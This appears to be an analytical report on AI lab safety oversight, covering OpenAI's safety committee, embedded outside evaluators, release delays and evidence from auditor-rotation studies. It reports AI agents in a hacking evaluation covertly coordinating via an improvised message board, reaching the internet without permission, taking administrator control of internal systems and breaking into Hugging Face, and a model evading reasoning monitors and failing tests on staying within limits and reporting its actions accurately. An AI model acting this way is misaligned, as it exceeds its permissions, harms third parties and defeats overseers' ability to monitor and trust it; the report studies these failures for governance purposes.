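Christiano, who joined in September, may be better able than most directors to tell when a briefing leaves something out, because he led alignment research at OpenAI and knows both the subject and the company. However, he may also have friends there. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

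He also wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, appointing someone well known for worrying about AI doesn't yet count for much, because outsiders would need to see what the committee does differently.

Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. When the OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment, it said that in that government role he would stay out of all matters related to OpenAI and all model evaluations. The recusal does not restrict his work on the committee, but it means the government can no longer use one of its most experienced people to evaluate models from OpenAI or any other developer.

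### Outside evaluators inside the labs

An outside auditor has no vote on a release but can see evidence that part-time directors seldom see, and can sometimes publish it. Earlier arrangements gave auditors little access to evidence and little freedom to publish it. METR warned in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that people should not think it had audited GPT-4 or Claude. It lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, worked under a confidentiality agreement, and had no formal assurance that its results would affect the decision to release.

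In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators such as METR. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

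Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a team that works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. OpenAI announced narrower pilots with four organisations in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, also with limited access.

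| Evaluators | What they can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic cannot veto findings, but it can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls within them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records for four months; conversations mainly with pre-approved staff | What employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
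| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests for six weeks | Nothing about models that are only in internal use; OpenAI can ask for other redactions |

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. She added that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, which matters because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

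After the dispute over Tomek Korbak's contacts with METR, a list of approved employees at least lets the people on it know that they may talk. But someone who has noticed a problem and isn't on the list has to rely on the company to allow a proper conversation, and may not want to draw attention by asking.

The assessors do have some freedom in what they investigate and report. METR can set its own priorities when it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers if redactions weaken the evidence for a conclusion.

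#### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement?

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. METR says AI companies have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which the companies charge for use. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to test its models and safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the biggest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code.

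Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators need independence and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may not fully meet that standard, because consultants who expect years of work from Anthropic have a reason to keep it happy.

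The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's assessments are meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It may still make the models safer, but it gives outsiders less information.

The labs also control how long the evaluators stay. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Hwang and Kim's results suggest taking such ties seriously, even when no money is involved.

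Gyges is right that METR cannot stop Anthropic from doing anything, but METR has published findings that the labs probably did not welcome. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined four companies' internal use of AI and concluded that AI agents plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, though not very robust ones. In November METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development, and NPR noted that the report prompted calls for new regulation.

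Outside evaluators and outside directors could make up for each other's weaknesses. Transluce will give OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee its unredacted findings and can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving its testers, it could not tell the public, but it could tell directors who have the power to halt the release. However, the pilot lasts only six weeks from early December, and the parties have not settled the details of the fuller assessment they plan to begin in early 2027.

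## Have AI labs' safety committees stopped or delayed releases?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has formally asked the company to delay models twice, according to its chair, Zico Kolter. No other safety committee at a leading lab is publicly known to have held a model back. Executives announced most other known delays, and outsiders usually can't tell whether a committee pressed for them.

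| Who is known to have decided | What they delayed | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Models, on two occasions before mid-May 2026 | Which models, when, why and for how long |
| OpenAI's leadership | A model with downloadable weights, July 2025 | Whether a committee asked for the delay |
| OpenAI's leadership | GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | What the board's committee decided |
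| OpenAI's leadership | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Whether either committee had a part |
| Anthropic's chief executive | Training of the next model and general release of new frontier models, November 2026 | Whether the board or the trust had a part |
| Italy's data protection authority | ChatGPT in Italy, for four weeks in 2023 | Little, since the authority announced its order and its reasons |

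### What Kolter told the court

For more than a year after OpenAI's safety committee gained the power to delay releases, nobody outside the company knew whether it had done so. Kolter, who leads the committee, declined to say in an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), because the committee's proceedings are confidential.

Kolter answered the question in May 2026, when he testified in Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit against OpenAI by its co-founder Elon Musk. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that many other times the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed models. He testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

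Kolter's sworn testimony is the best evidence that a safety committee has changed the timing of a lab's model releases. However, he was describing his own committee's work, and nobody has published its records.

Leadership may not have pushed back because it accepts whatever the committee decides, or because the committee has so far asked only for things that leadership didn't mind giving. OpenAI could easily accept a week's delay to repair a filter, but it would lose a great deal by delaying its main model for three months just as a rival was launching one. We don't know which kind of delay Kolter meant, so we can't tell whether the committee has ever enforced a finding that leaders did not want.

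The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones, though a count of formal vetoes would leave them out. A committee can refuse to finish its review until it has seen a missing test. Leadership then has to supply the test or miss the launch date, and the committee doesn't have to accuse anyone.

One of the delays Kolter described could be the one Sam Altman announced in July 2025, though neither man has publicly connected the two. Altman wrote that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests on a model whose weights anyone could download, and the company released it the following month. A company can't take such a model back, so a committee would have had good reason to ask for more tests.

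### The board that Microsoft bypassed

OpenAI and Microsoft had an earlier committee, the joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models before the public could use them. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose of The New York Times about Microsoft's tests in India in a 2024 interview. He said he had been told that the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used an OpenAI model, but later confirmed that they had and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

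Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that OpenAI's directors learned of the breach by accident, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting and asked about it. Hagey also reported that Altman had told the directors that the joint board had approved three new GPT-4 features. When Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the approval documents, she found that the joint board had approved only one of them.

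The joint board's formal powers made no difference in India, because nobody submitted the release to it. OpenAI's current committee has stronger legal powers, but it also relies on the company to tell it what needs reviewing.

### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents working on one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations broke into Hugging Face's systems. Not For Private Gain reports that about 700 agents took part. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a committee that reviewed only releases would not have reviewed it.

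The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to |
| 27 June | After a security alert, staff traced suspicious activity to the hacking evaluation; the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
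| 5 July | Staff investigated a crashed internal service and found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations |
| 11–13 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 20 July | OpenAI realised that its models were probably responsible |
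| 21 July | OpenAI announced this publicly |

Staff had seen part of the problem about eight weeks before OpenAI understood it. The break-in began four days after the evaluations resumed. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in a week afterward, when Hugging Face had already announced the attack.

Knowledge of the agents' message board seems not to have reached OpenAI's directors. The responders on 27 June recognised that agents were using an internal service to pass messages, but OpenAI writes that on 5 July the leaders in charge of incident response did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. The Safety and Security Committee probably didn't know either, unless someone had told it directly. Executives had reportedly heard a more general warning about poor monitoring months earlier.

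The decision on 27 June also shows that a formal veto may matter little. Whoever was on call had to decide whether to stop the evaluation, a safety decision with serious consequences that probably looked like a routine technical question at the time. A committee can't review every such decision, so it has to make sure staff know which warning signs to escalate.

#### The committee's part in the response

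More is known about the committee's role after the break-in. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that it was regularly briefing the committee on its new security controls and how they affected research. A week later it promised to go over the finished review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

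The technical report, published on 26 August, states that the investigation and the repairs "have been subject to review" through the company's usual safety governance, and describes the two bodies' general roles. It does not give either body's conclusions. It also does not say whether the committee knew about the events of May and June when they happened, or whether anyone asked it before the evaluations resumed on 7 July. Not For Private Gain could not establish this either.

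If the committee oversees the review, it would be judging itself, because the review should also examine why the directors did not hear of the danger sooner, or what they did if they had heard. OpenAI partly dealt with this by letting METR and Redwood Research publish their own report, but that report covered the agents' behaviour and not the company's decisions.

#### Could OpenAI have prevented it?

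Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's disclosures "strongly" suggest the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concluded that the company had missed several warnings or failed to act on them.

OpenAI has conceded much of this. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, that they "should have". It also admits that it was not running its monitors of models' written reasoning on these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

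OpenAI describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages that misled agents. Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were, much as anaesthetists judged the same care more harshly when the outcome was bad. Still, by 5 July staff knew that someone had taken control of an internal service, which was clearly serious even at the time.

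OpenAI has since changed how it responds to alerts. When a monitor raises an alert of the highest severity, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 27 June, the evaluation continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, employees don't have to make the case for stopping, which should make it easier to act on an unwelcome finding.

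The company also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Its description of those rules does not cover when the board's committee must be told or whether an executive can overrule the staff who paused the run.

### How OpenAI cleared GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was preparing GPT-6 Astra while it dealt with the break-in. It paused two weeks of training on models meant for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the company's own framework also required it to slow Astra's development.

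The large training run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI restarted it two days later and released Astra on 3 September, after leadership judged the safeguards sufficient.

It is much less clear what the board's committee did. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that appears to retell a TechCrunch report, says the committee has the final word on releases such as Astra. If so, the committee must at least have let the release go ahead. The article also says that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent security incidents, and that OpenAI did not answer a question about his view of its approach to safety.

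*Path to Astra*, which explains why OpenAI considered the model safe enough, does not mention the committee, and neither does the *Safety overview* (2026) that OpenAI published with the release. Nobody outside the company knows whether the members voted, whether any disagreed, or whether they asked for any of Astra's protections. They may have insisted on limiting the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, or may have learned of that limit in a briefing.

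One hard question the committee had to settle was whether Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, or was just harder to catch. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. In a hypothetical case where a monitor caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 45% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if the two models misbehaved equally often.

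OpenAI points out that Astra evaded its monitors mainly when testers had told it to, and that it did better in other tests of whether it respects restrictions. That may well justify the release. A record of how the committee weighed these results would show whether it examined the company's reasoning or was only told about it.

OpenAI says that Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face, but according to the technical report, a different model from the same family gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Although the two models had different later training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour, a committee deciding on Astra would still have wanted to know about the incident.

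#### Deciding without a written standard

Not For Private Gain mainly objects to OpenAI placing Astra at the Critical level before its Preparedness Framework set out safeguards for that level. OpenAI had planned to add them before any model got that far. The coalition concludes that OpenAI was improvising its protections.

OpenAI responds that it adopted stricter controls first and would change the framework to match. It announced the rewrite of the framework on 18 August, two weeks before it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient. It has also described the new protections in some detail. They include an alignment check, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend and can block a model of Astra's kind from internal use. This check addresses a gap that became clear over the summer, since the prototype behind the break-in was in internal use only.

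The protections may be good, but the order in which OpenAI acted weakened its reviewers. If the framework had required monitors to catch 80% of hidden underperformance before a release at the Critical level, a member of the Safety Advisory Group could have pointed to the result of less than 11% and said that the model had failed. Without such a rule, she would have had to persuade leadership that the result was too low, and leadership would have decided what was high enough.

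The coalition also calls the Frontier Governance Framework, which California can enforce, a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. The coalition says the newer document omits the duty to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level, and no longer has the Safety Advisory Group judge whether safeguards are sufficient. The newer document also applies largely to models that people outside the company can use. OpenAI could therefore drop some of its stricter promises without breaking the rules that carry a fine.

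### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Internal tests had raised doubts about whether the model stayed within its authorised limits and reported its actions accurately, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026).

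OpenAI probably lost something by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), retelling a Wall Street Journal report in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, writes that the company had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

This is the clearest public case of a lab abandoning a planned release because of how a model behaved in tests. But it is poor evidence about committees, because neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the Safety and Security Committee is publicly known to have played a part. The advisory group may have recommended against the release. Leadership may have withdrawn the model because it expected the board's committee to block the release, in which case the committee influenced the decision without using its power. Or the safety staff may have convinced the executives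 before any committee met.

OpenAI's framework may have left leadership little choice. For a model with Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI requires good behaviour as one of the safeguards, because such a model could do serious harm on its own. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as capable as its predecessor, poor results on staying within limits could have meant the framework forbade its release.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

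On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

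It is not publicly known whether the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust or the Responsible Scaling Officer asked for any of this. Directors appointed by the Trust hold a majority on the board, so they could have pressed for a delay. But Amodei had argued publicly for slowing down, so he may not have needed pressure.

If Anthropic's leader made the decision himself, it shows that he was willing to accept a delay, but not that anyone could have imposed one on him. He could presumably also end the pause. Since Anthropic has dropped its unconditional commitment to pause, a trustee who thought the filters were still too weak in the spring might be unable to cite a rule the company had broken.

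The delay's effect on safety may be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A delay can also give people time to fix faults, a benefit the estimate doesn't measure.

Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. The delay would give the officer and the trustees time to study a model before the company relies on it, if anyone is required to show them the results.

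### When outsiders stop a release

An outside authority does not depend on the company for pay or promotion. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data because of concerns about privacy and the lack of age checks. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it four weeks later, after making changes. The authority did not have to persuade anyone at OpenAI, and its order and reasons were public. But it was enforcing privacy law, which gave it a clear legal basis, rather than judging whether a model was too dangerous to release.

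The US government does not appear to have ordered the delay of Astra. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans.

### How to read a record with few vetoes

A committee that rarely stops a release may be weak, or it may be so effective that staff fix problems before they submit a model. The number of vetoes can be the same in both cases.

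At one hypothetical lab, the committee catches 80% of serious problems, and staff know this, so they submit few models that have any. At another, it catches only 10%, so staff have little reason to be careful.

| Out of 100 models submitted | Lab with a strong committee | Lab with a weak committee |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a serious problem | 5 | 40 |
| Models the committee stops | 4 | 4 |
| Models released with a serious problem | 1 | 36 |

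Both committees stop four models, but the second lab releases 36 times as many dangerous models as the first. If a lab published only its vetoes, outsiders couldn't tell which kind of committee it had.

OpenAI added many protections to Astra before releasing it. Staff may have been preparing for a demanding committee, or the company may have been reacting to an embarrassing break-in and attention from regulators. The weeks before the break-in are evidence against the first explanation, since staff could see a serious problem and do not seem to have escalated it. However, that happened during internal testing, and the committee may be better informed about releases.

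Several disclosures would help to separate a strong committee from a weak one:

- **How many models the committee reviewed, and how many had serious problems when leadership first called them ready.** In the example, this figure is 5 at one lab and 40 at the other. Counting unfinished versions would be unfair, because they are supposed to have faults.
- **What the committee asked for and what leadership did about it.** This should include requests for more data, which Kolter says also caused delays.
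- **How often the staff group, leadership and the board's committee disagreed.** If they never disagree in dozens of difficult cases, the later reviewers are probably not adding much.
- **When staff first noticed each serious incident and when the committee first heard of it.** For the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has published the first date but not the second. If the committee learned of the problem in May, it has to explain why the tests went on. If it learned in July, the channel to it is broken.
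- **Which serious problems came to light after release, and whether the committee had seen them.** Outside testers can supply part of this without the lab's help.

Not For Private Gain has asked for some of the same information. It wants OpenAI to disclose when the committee has required safeguards or delayed a model, in the annual public report required by the company's agreements with the two states. It also wants to know how the company kept the committee informed of incidents before the break-in, and whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

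Labs have good reasons to keep some of this private. A detailed account of why a committee stopped a model could reveal an unreleased product or alert attackers to an unfixed weakness. Members may also speak less freely if they expect their arguments to become public. A lab could avoid most of these problems by publishing only totals and dates, after a six-month delay, and letting an outside auditor check them against the minutes.

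Publishing a committee's vetoes could also change how the committee and leadership behave. A committee that wanted to look tough might formally object to faults that staff were already fixing, and leadership might keep serious disputes informal, like the hospitals that preferred 30-day suspensions. Reporting each request with its outcome would make both harder to do.

Even if a lab honestly reported how many releases its committee stopped, it would take years to learn much from the figures, because a lab makes so few major releases. A committee that stops one release in ten, on average, has a 12% chance of stopping none of the next 20 (0.9²⁰). The dates on which a committee hears of incidents would probably give clearer evidence sooner, since each one shows directly whether a warning reached the committee.

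## Does it help to rotate reviewers or assign them at random?

Assigning reviewers at random can work well when somebody independent also pays them and checks their reports. The evidence for rotation, in which a new reviewer takes over after a set time, is weaker. Inspectors who keep returning to the same factory seem to miss more, but researchers disagree about whether forcing companies to change their auditors improves audits. Rotating an AI lab's own staff through a safety committee has a further problem, because each member eventually goes back to work for managers whose models she judged.

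### Loyalty, fresh eyes and lost knowledge

A reviewer who works with the same people for years may come to like them and accept what they say without checking it. She may also keep looking for whatever caused trouble last time and overlook a new kind of problem. A replacement has no friendships or earlier approvals to protect. Knowing that a successor will soon go through her work may also make the outgoing reviewer more careful.

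The main drawback of rotating reviewers is lost knowledge. A new reviewer needs time to learn how an organisation works and may miss an error that her predecessor would have spotted. She also has less reason to learn if she knows she will leave soon. Florio (2024), in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, sets out both sides of this argument for company auditors.

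The effects depend on what exactly changes:

| Arrangement | What changes | What can stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | The reviewer leaves on a known date | The person who appoints the successor |
| Rotation of individuals | A colleague from the same organisation takes over | The reviewers' employer and its methods |
| Rotation of firms | A different organisation takes over | The client still chooses and pays the reviewer |
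| Random assignment | Chance decides who reviews which case | The pool of candidates |

A fixed term protects a reviewer only if leadership can't end it early, and it works better if nobody can renew it. Italian companies used to appoint audit firms for three-year terms, renewable twice. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016) studied that system in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*. They expected audits to be weaker in the first two terms than in the last, because the auditor still hoped to be reappointed. A lab committee member who needed the chief executive's support for a second term would have the same reason to be agreeable.

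### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on random assignment comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required many highly polluting factories to hire an auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the regulator. The factories chose their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average. A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

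Gujarat's rotation rule already barred any firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors misled the regulator anyway. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for soot and dust, and put 73% of plants just below it. When independent engineers measured the same pollution, 59% of their readings were over the limit.

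The researchers and the regulator divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the old system, and the other had a new one for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the real cost of the work.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
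- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the change.

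Actual pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants in the comparison group. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The size of the effect depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

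The experiment can't show how much of this came from random assignment, because each plant got either the whole package or none of it. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they expected the parts to depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would compete to be lenient even if a central fund paid them. If nobody repeated the measurements, a factory could bribe the auditor it was assigned. Random assignment would also achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

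Reported pollution jumped at the new-system plants when the accuracy payments began, which is some evidence that the payments had an effect. But they began at all of those plants at the same time, so something else that changed that year could explain part of the jump.

The regulator's willingness to act probably mattered too. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had lost their electricity or water supply as a penalty. Honest reports gave plants a reason to clean up because they would be read by a regulator with the power to penalize them.

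### Inspectors who keep coming back

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied familiarity on its own, though without an experiment. It analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply large companies. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations (6.2 instead of 6.5 per audit). The study compared audits of the same factory and accounted for the usual improvement from one audit to the next, so better conditions are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

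Who paid for the audit made a bigger difference. Teams reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer did. More experienced auditors reported more violations, though each extra year of experience added less. Familiarity with the factory therefore seems to make auditors lenient, not long service in the job. A lab applying this result would move experienced reviewers between teams rather than replace them with novices.

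A low count of violations is ambiguous because the factory may have improved. George Ball gave this reason in Today's Medical Developments for using product recalls, which are hard to manipulate, in his study of medical-device plants. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) found that inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) predicted later recalls well when the investigator was new to the plant, but became unreliable as the same investigator returned. The risk of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. The last figure is less certain because the study included only 171 third visits, compared with 1,285 second visits.

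Siemsen suggests that plants relax their standards once managers know the investigator, though the FDA may also have sent the same people back to plants that already worried it. If familiarity is the cause, rotation would be cheap. INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) gives the researchers' estimate that it would prevent about 100 recalls a year for $800,000 in extra travel, or $8,000 per recall. The FDA might not need a new investigator every time, because the researchers found that a rule against sending the same person twice in a row also removed the problem.

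### Compulsory changes of company auditor

Governments have tried rotation on a much larger scale in company auditing. In the United States, the partner who leads a company's audit must hand over to a colleague after five years and can't return to that audit for another five. The European Union makes listed companies, banks and insurers change the audit firm itself, normally after ten years, though countries can allow longer. South Korea had a similar rule for a few years and then dropped it.

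Studies disagree on whether compulsory rotation helps. Florio's review of 128 studies classes 43 as favourable, 41 as unfavourable, 33 as neutral and 11 as mixed. This count gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones, and many of the studies didn't observe compulsory rotation at all. Of the 80 that looked only at changing firms, 52 came from countries that had never required rotation, and researchers often had to draw conclusions from how long auditors had served.

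Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, used better data, from the US audit regulator's confidential records on 3,333 companies. On average, audits did not get worse over a partner's five-year term, and there was little sign that they improved when a new partner took over. The final version, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, reaches the same conclusion. Five years may be too short for familiarity to do much damage, so the result doesn't show that partners could safely stay for 20 years.

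New partners generally put in extra hours in their first year, which may have made up for what they didn't know. At large companies, they seem to have "shadowed" the outgoing partner beforehand, which preserves knowledge but can also pass on the old partner's assumptions. Despite these efforts, a change of partner may do some harm. According to CFO Dive, a study led by Whited of 171 compulsory changes found some evidence of more material misstatements in the first year or years afterwards.

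Some audit partners left before their five years were up. When they left without an ordinary reason such as retirement or promotion, their clients had been more likely to correct their accounts in the year before. Gipper and colleagues think audit firms removed at least some of these partners for poor work. At an AI lab, an early departure could also mean leadership had removed a critic, so the committee's rules should require the board to record a reason whenever a member leaves before their term ends.

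Replacing the whole audit firm seems to bring a fresher view than replacing one partner. European auditors must publish the issues that needed the most attention, and Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?*, compared these lists from year to year in 29 countries. The lists changed considerably when a new firm took over but hardly at all when only the partner changed. The new lists weren't necessarily better, and the effect lasted only for the first year. In the American data, the regulator was also more likely to find faults in an audit just after a company had switched firms, probably because the new auditors didn't know the client.

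Replacing one employee on a lab's committee with another is more like changing the partner who leads an audit than changing the audit firm, because both employees work for the same lab and probably make some of the same mistakes.

### Drawing a panel from 40 people

Choosing reviewers at random doesn't make a panel independent if most of the pool has ties to the people involved. Timothy Patrick's lawyer said that three-quarters of the doctors in the Astoria area had ties to the clinic whose partners were judging him. If the hospital had drawn its panel of five at random from all the doctors in the area, a majority would have had ties to the clinic about 90% of the time.

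Suppose 40 people at an AI lab know enough to review a model. They work in five teams of eight, two of which built the model. If the lab draws a panel of six at random from all 40, there is a 96.5% chance that at least one member comes from those two teams. The lab could draw only from the other 24 people, but every member of the panel would still answer to the same chief executive.

If the lab reviews four models a year and draws a new six-person panel each time, it has to fill 24 places, so each of the 40 reviewers serves about once every 20 months. Between panels, a reviewer works for managers whose models she has judged or soon will, and one of them may decide on her promotion.

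Now suppose that five labs of this kind share a pool of 200 people, and that nobody reviews her own employer's models.

| | One lab's pool | Pool shared by five labs |
|---|---|---|
| People eligible to review a given model | 24 | 160 |
| How often each person serves, on average | Every 20 months | Every 20 months |
| How often each person reviews the same lab | Every 20 months | Every 6 years and 8 months |
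| Panel members who answer to that lab's leadership | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Sharing the pool doesn't reduce anyone's workload, but reviewers now judge their employer's competitors instead of their own bosses. A reviewer's employer might gain if she delayed a competitor's launch. She might also go easy on the competitor, hoping its staff would do the same for her employer. Random assignment makes private bargains harder because nobody knows who will review whom, but a general habit of leniency could still develop among five labs.

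Confidentiality would be a serious obstacle to rotating reviewers between labs. Each lab would have to show its rivals' employees unreleased models and unfixed weaknesses. It could make reviewers work on its own computers and keep them off competing projects for some months afterwards. But the reviewers would still remember what they had learned, and few labs would want to lose good researchers for that long.

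Competition law is another obstacle. If a panel of rivals' employees delayed a product, its maker could accuse them of using the review to shut out a competitor, as Patrick accused the clinic's partners of doing. The immunity that hospital reviewers now have doesn't cover reviews of AI models. The legal risk would probably be lower if the panel only reported technical findings to the lab's own board, but it then couldn't stop a release. The labs could avoid much of the problem by filling the pool with people from universities and nonprofits, including the outside evaluators who already work inside some labs, but there are fewer such people to choose from.

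A single lab could adopt other parts of the Gujarat design without any of these difficulties. The board's safety committee could choose who runs each safety test and have outsiders repeat a random sample. If a lab ran 50 tests and five gave wrong results, correctly repeating ten at random would have a 69% chance of catching at least one. Repeating tests could catch mistakes like the one in GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores, but it can't settle whether refusing 91.5% of forbidden requests is good enough. The committee would still need members who are free to say that it isn't.

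## Does it matter whom the safety reviewers report to?

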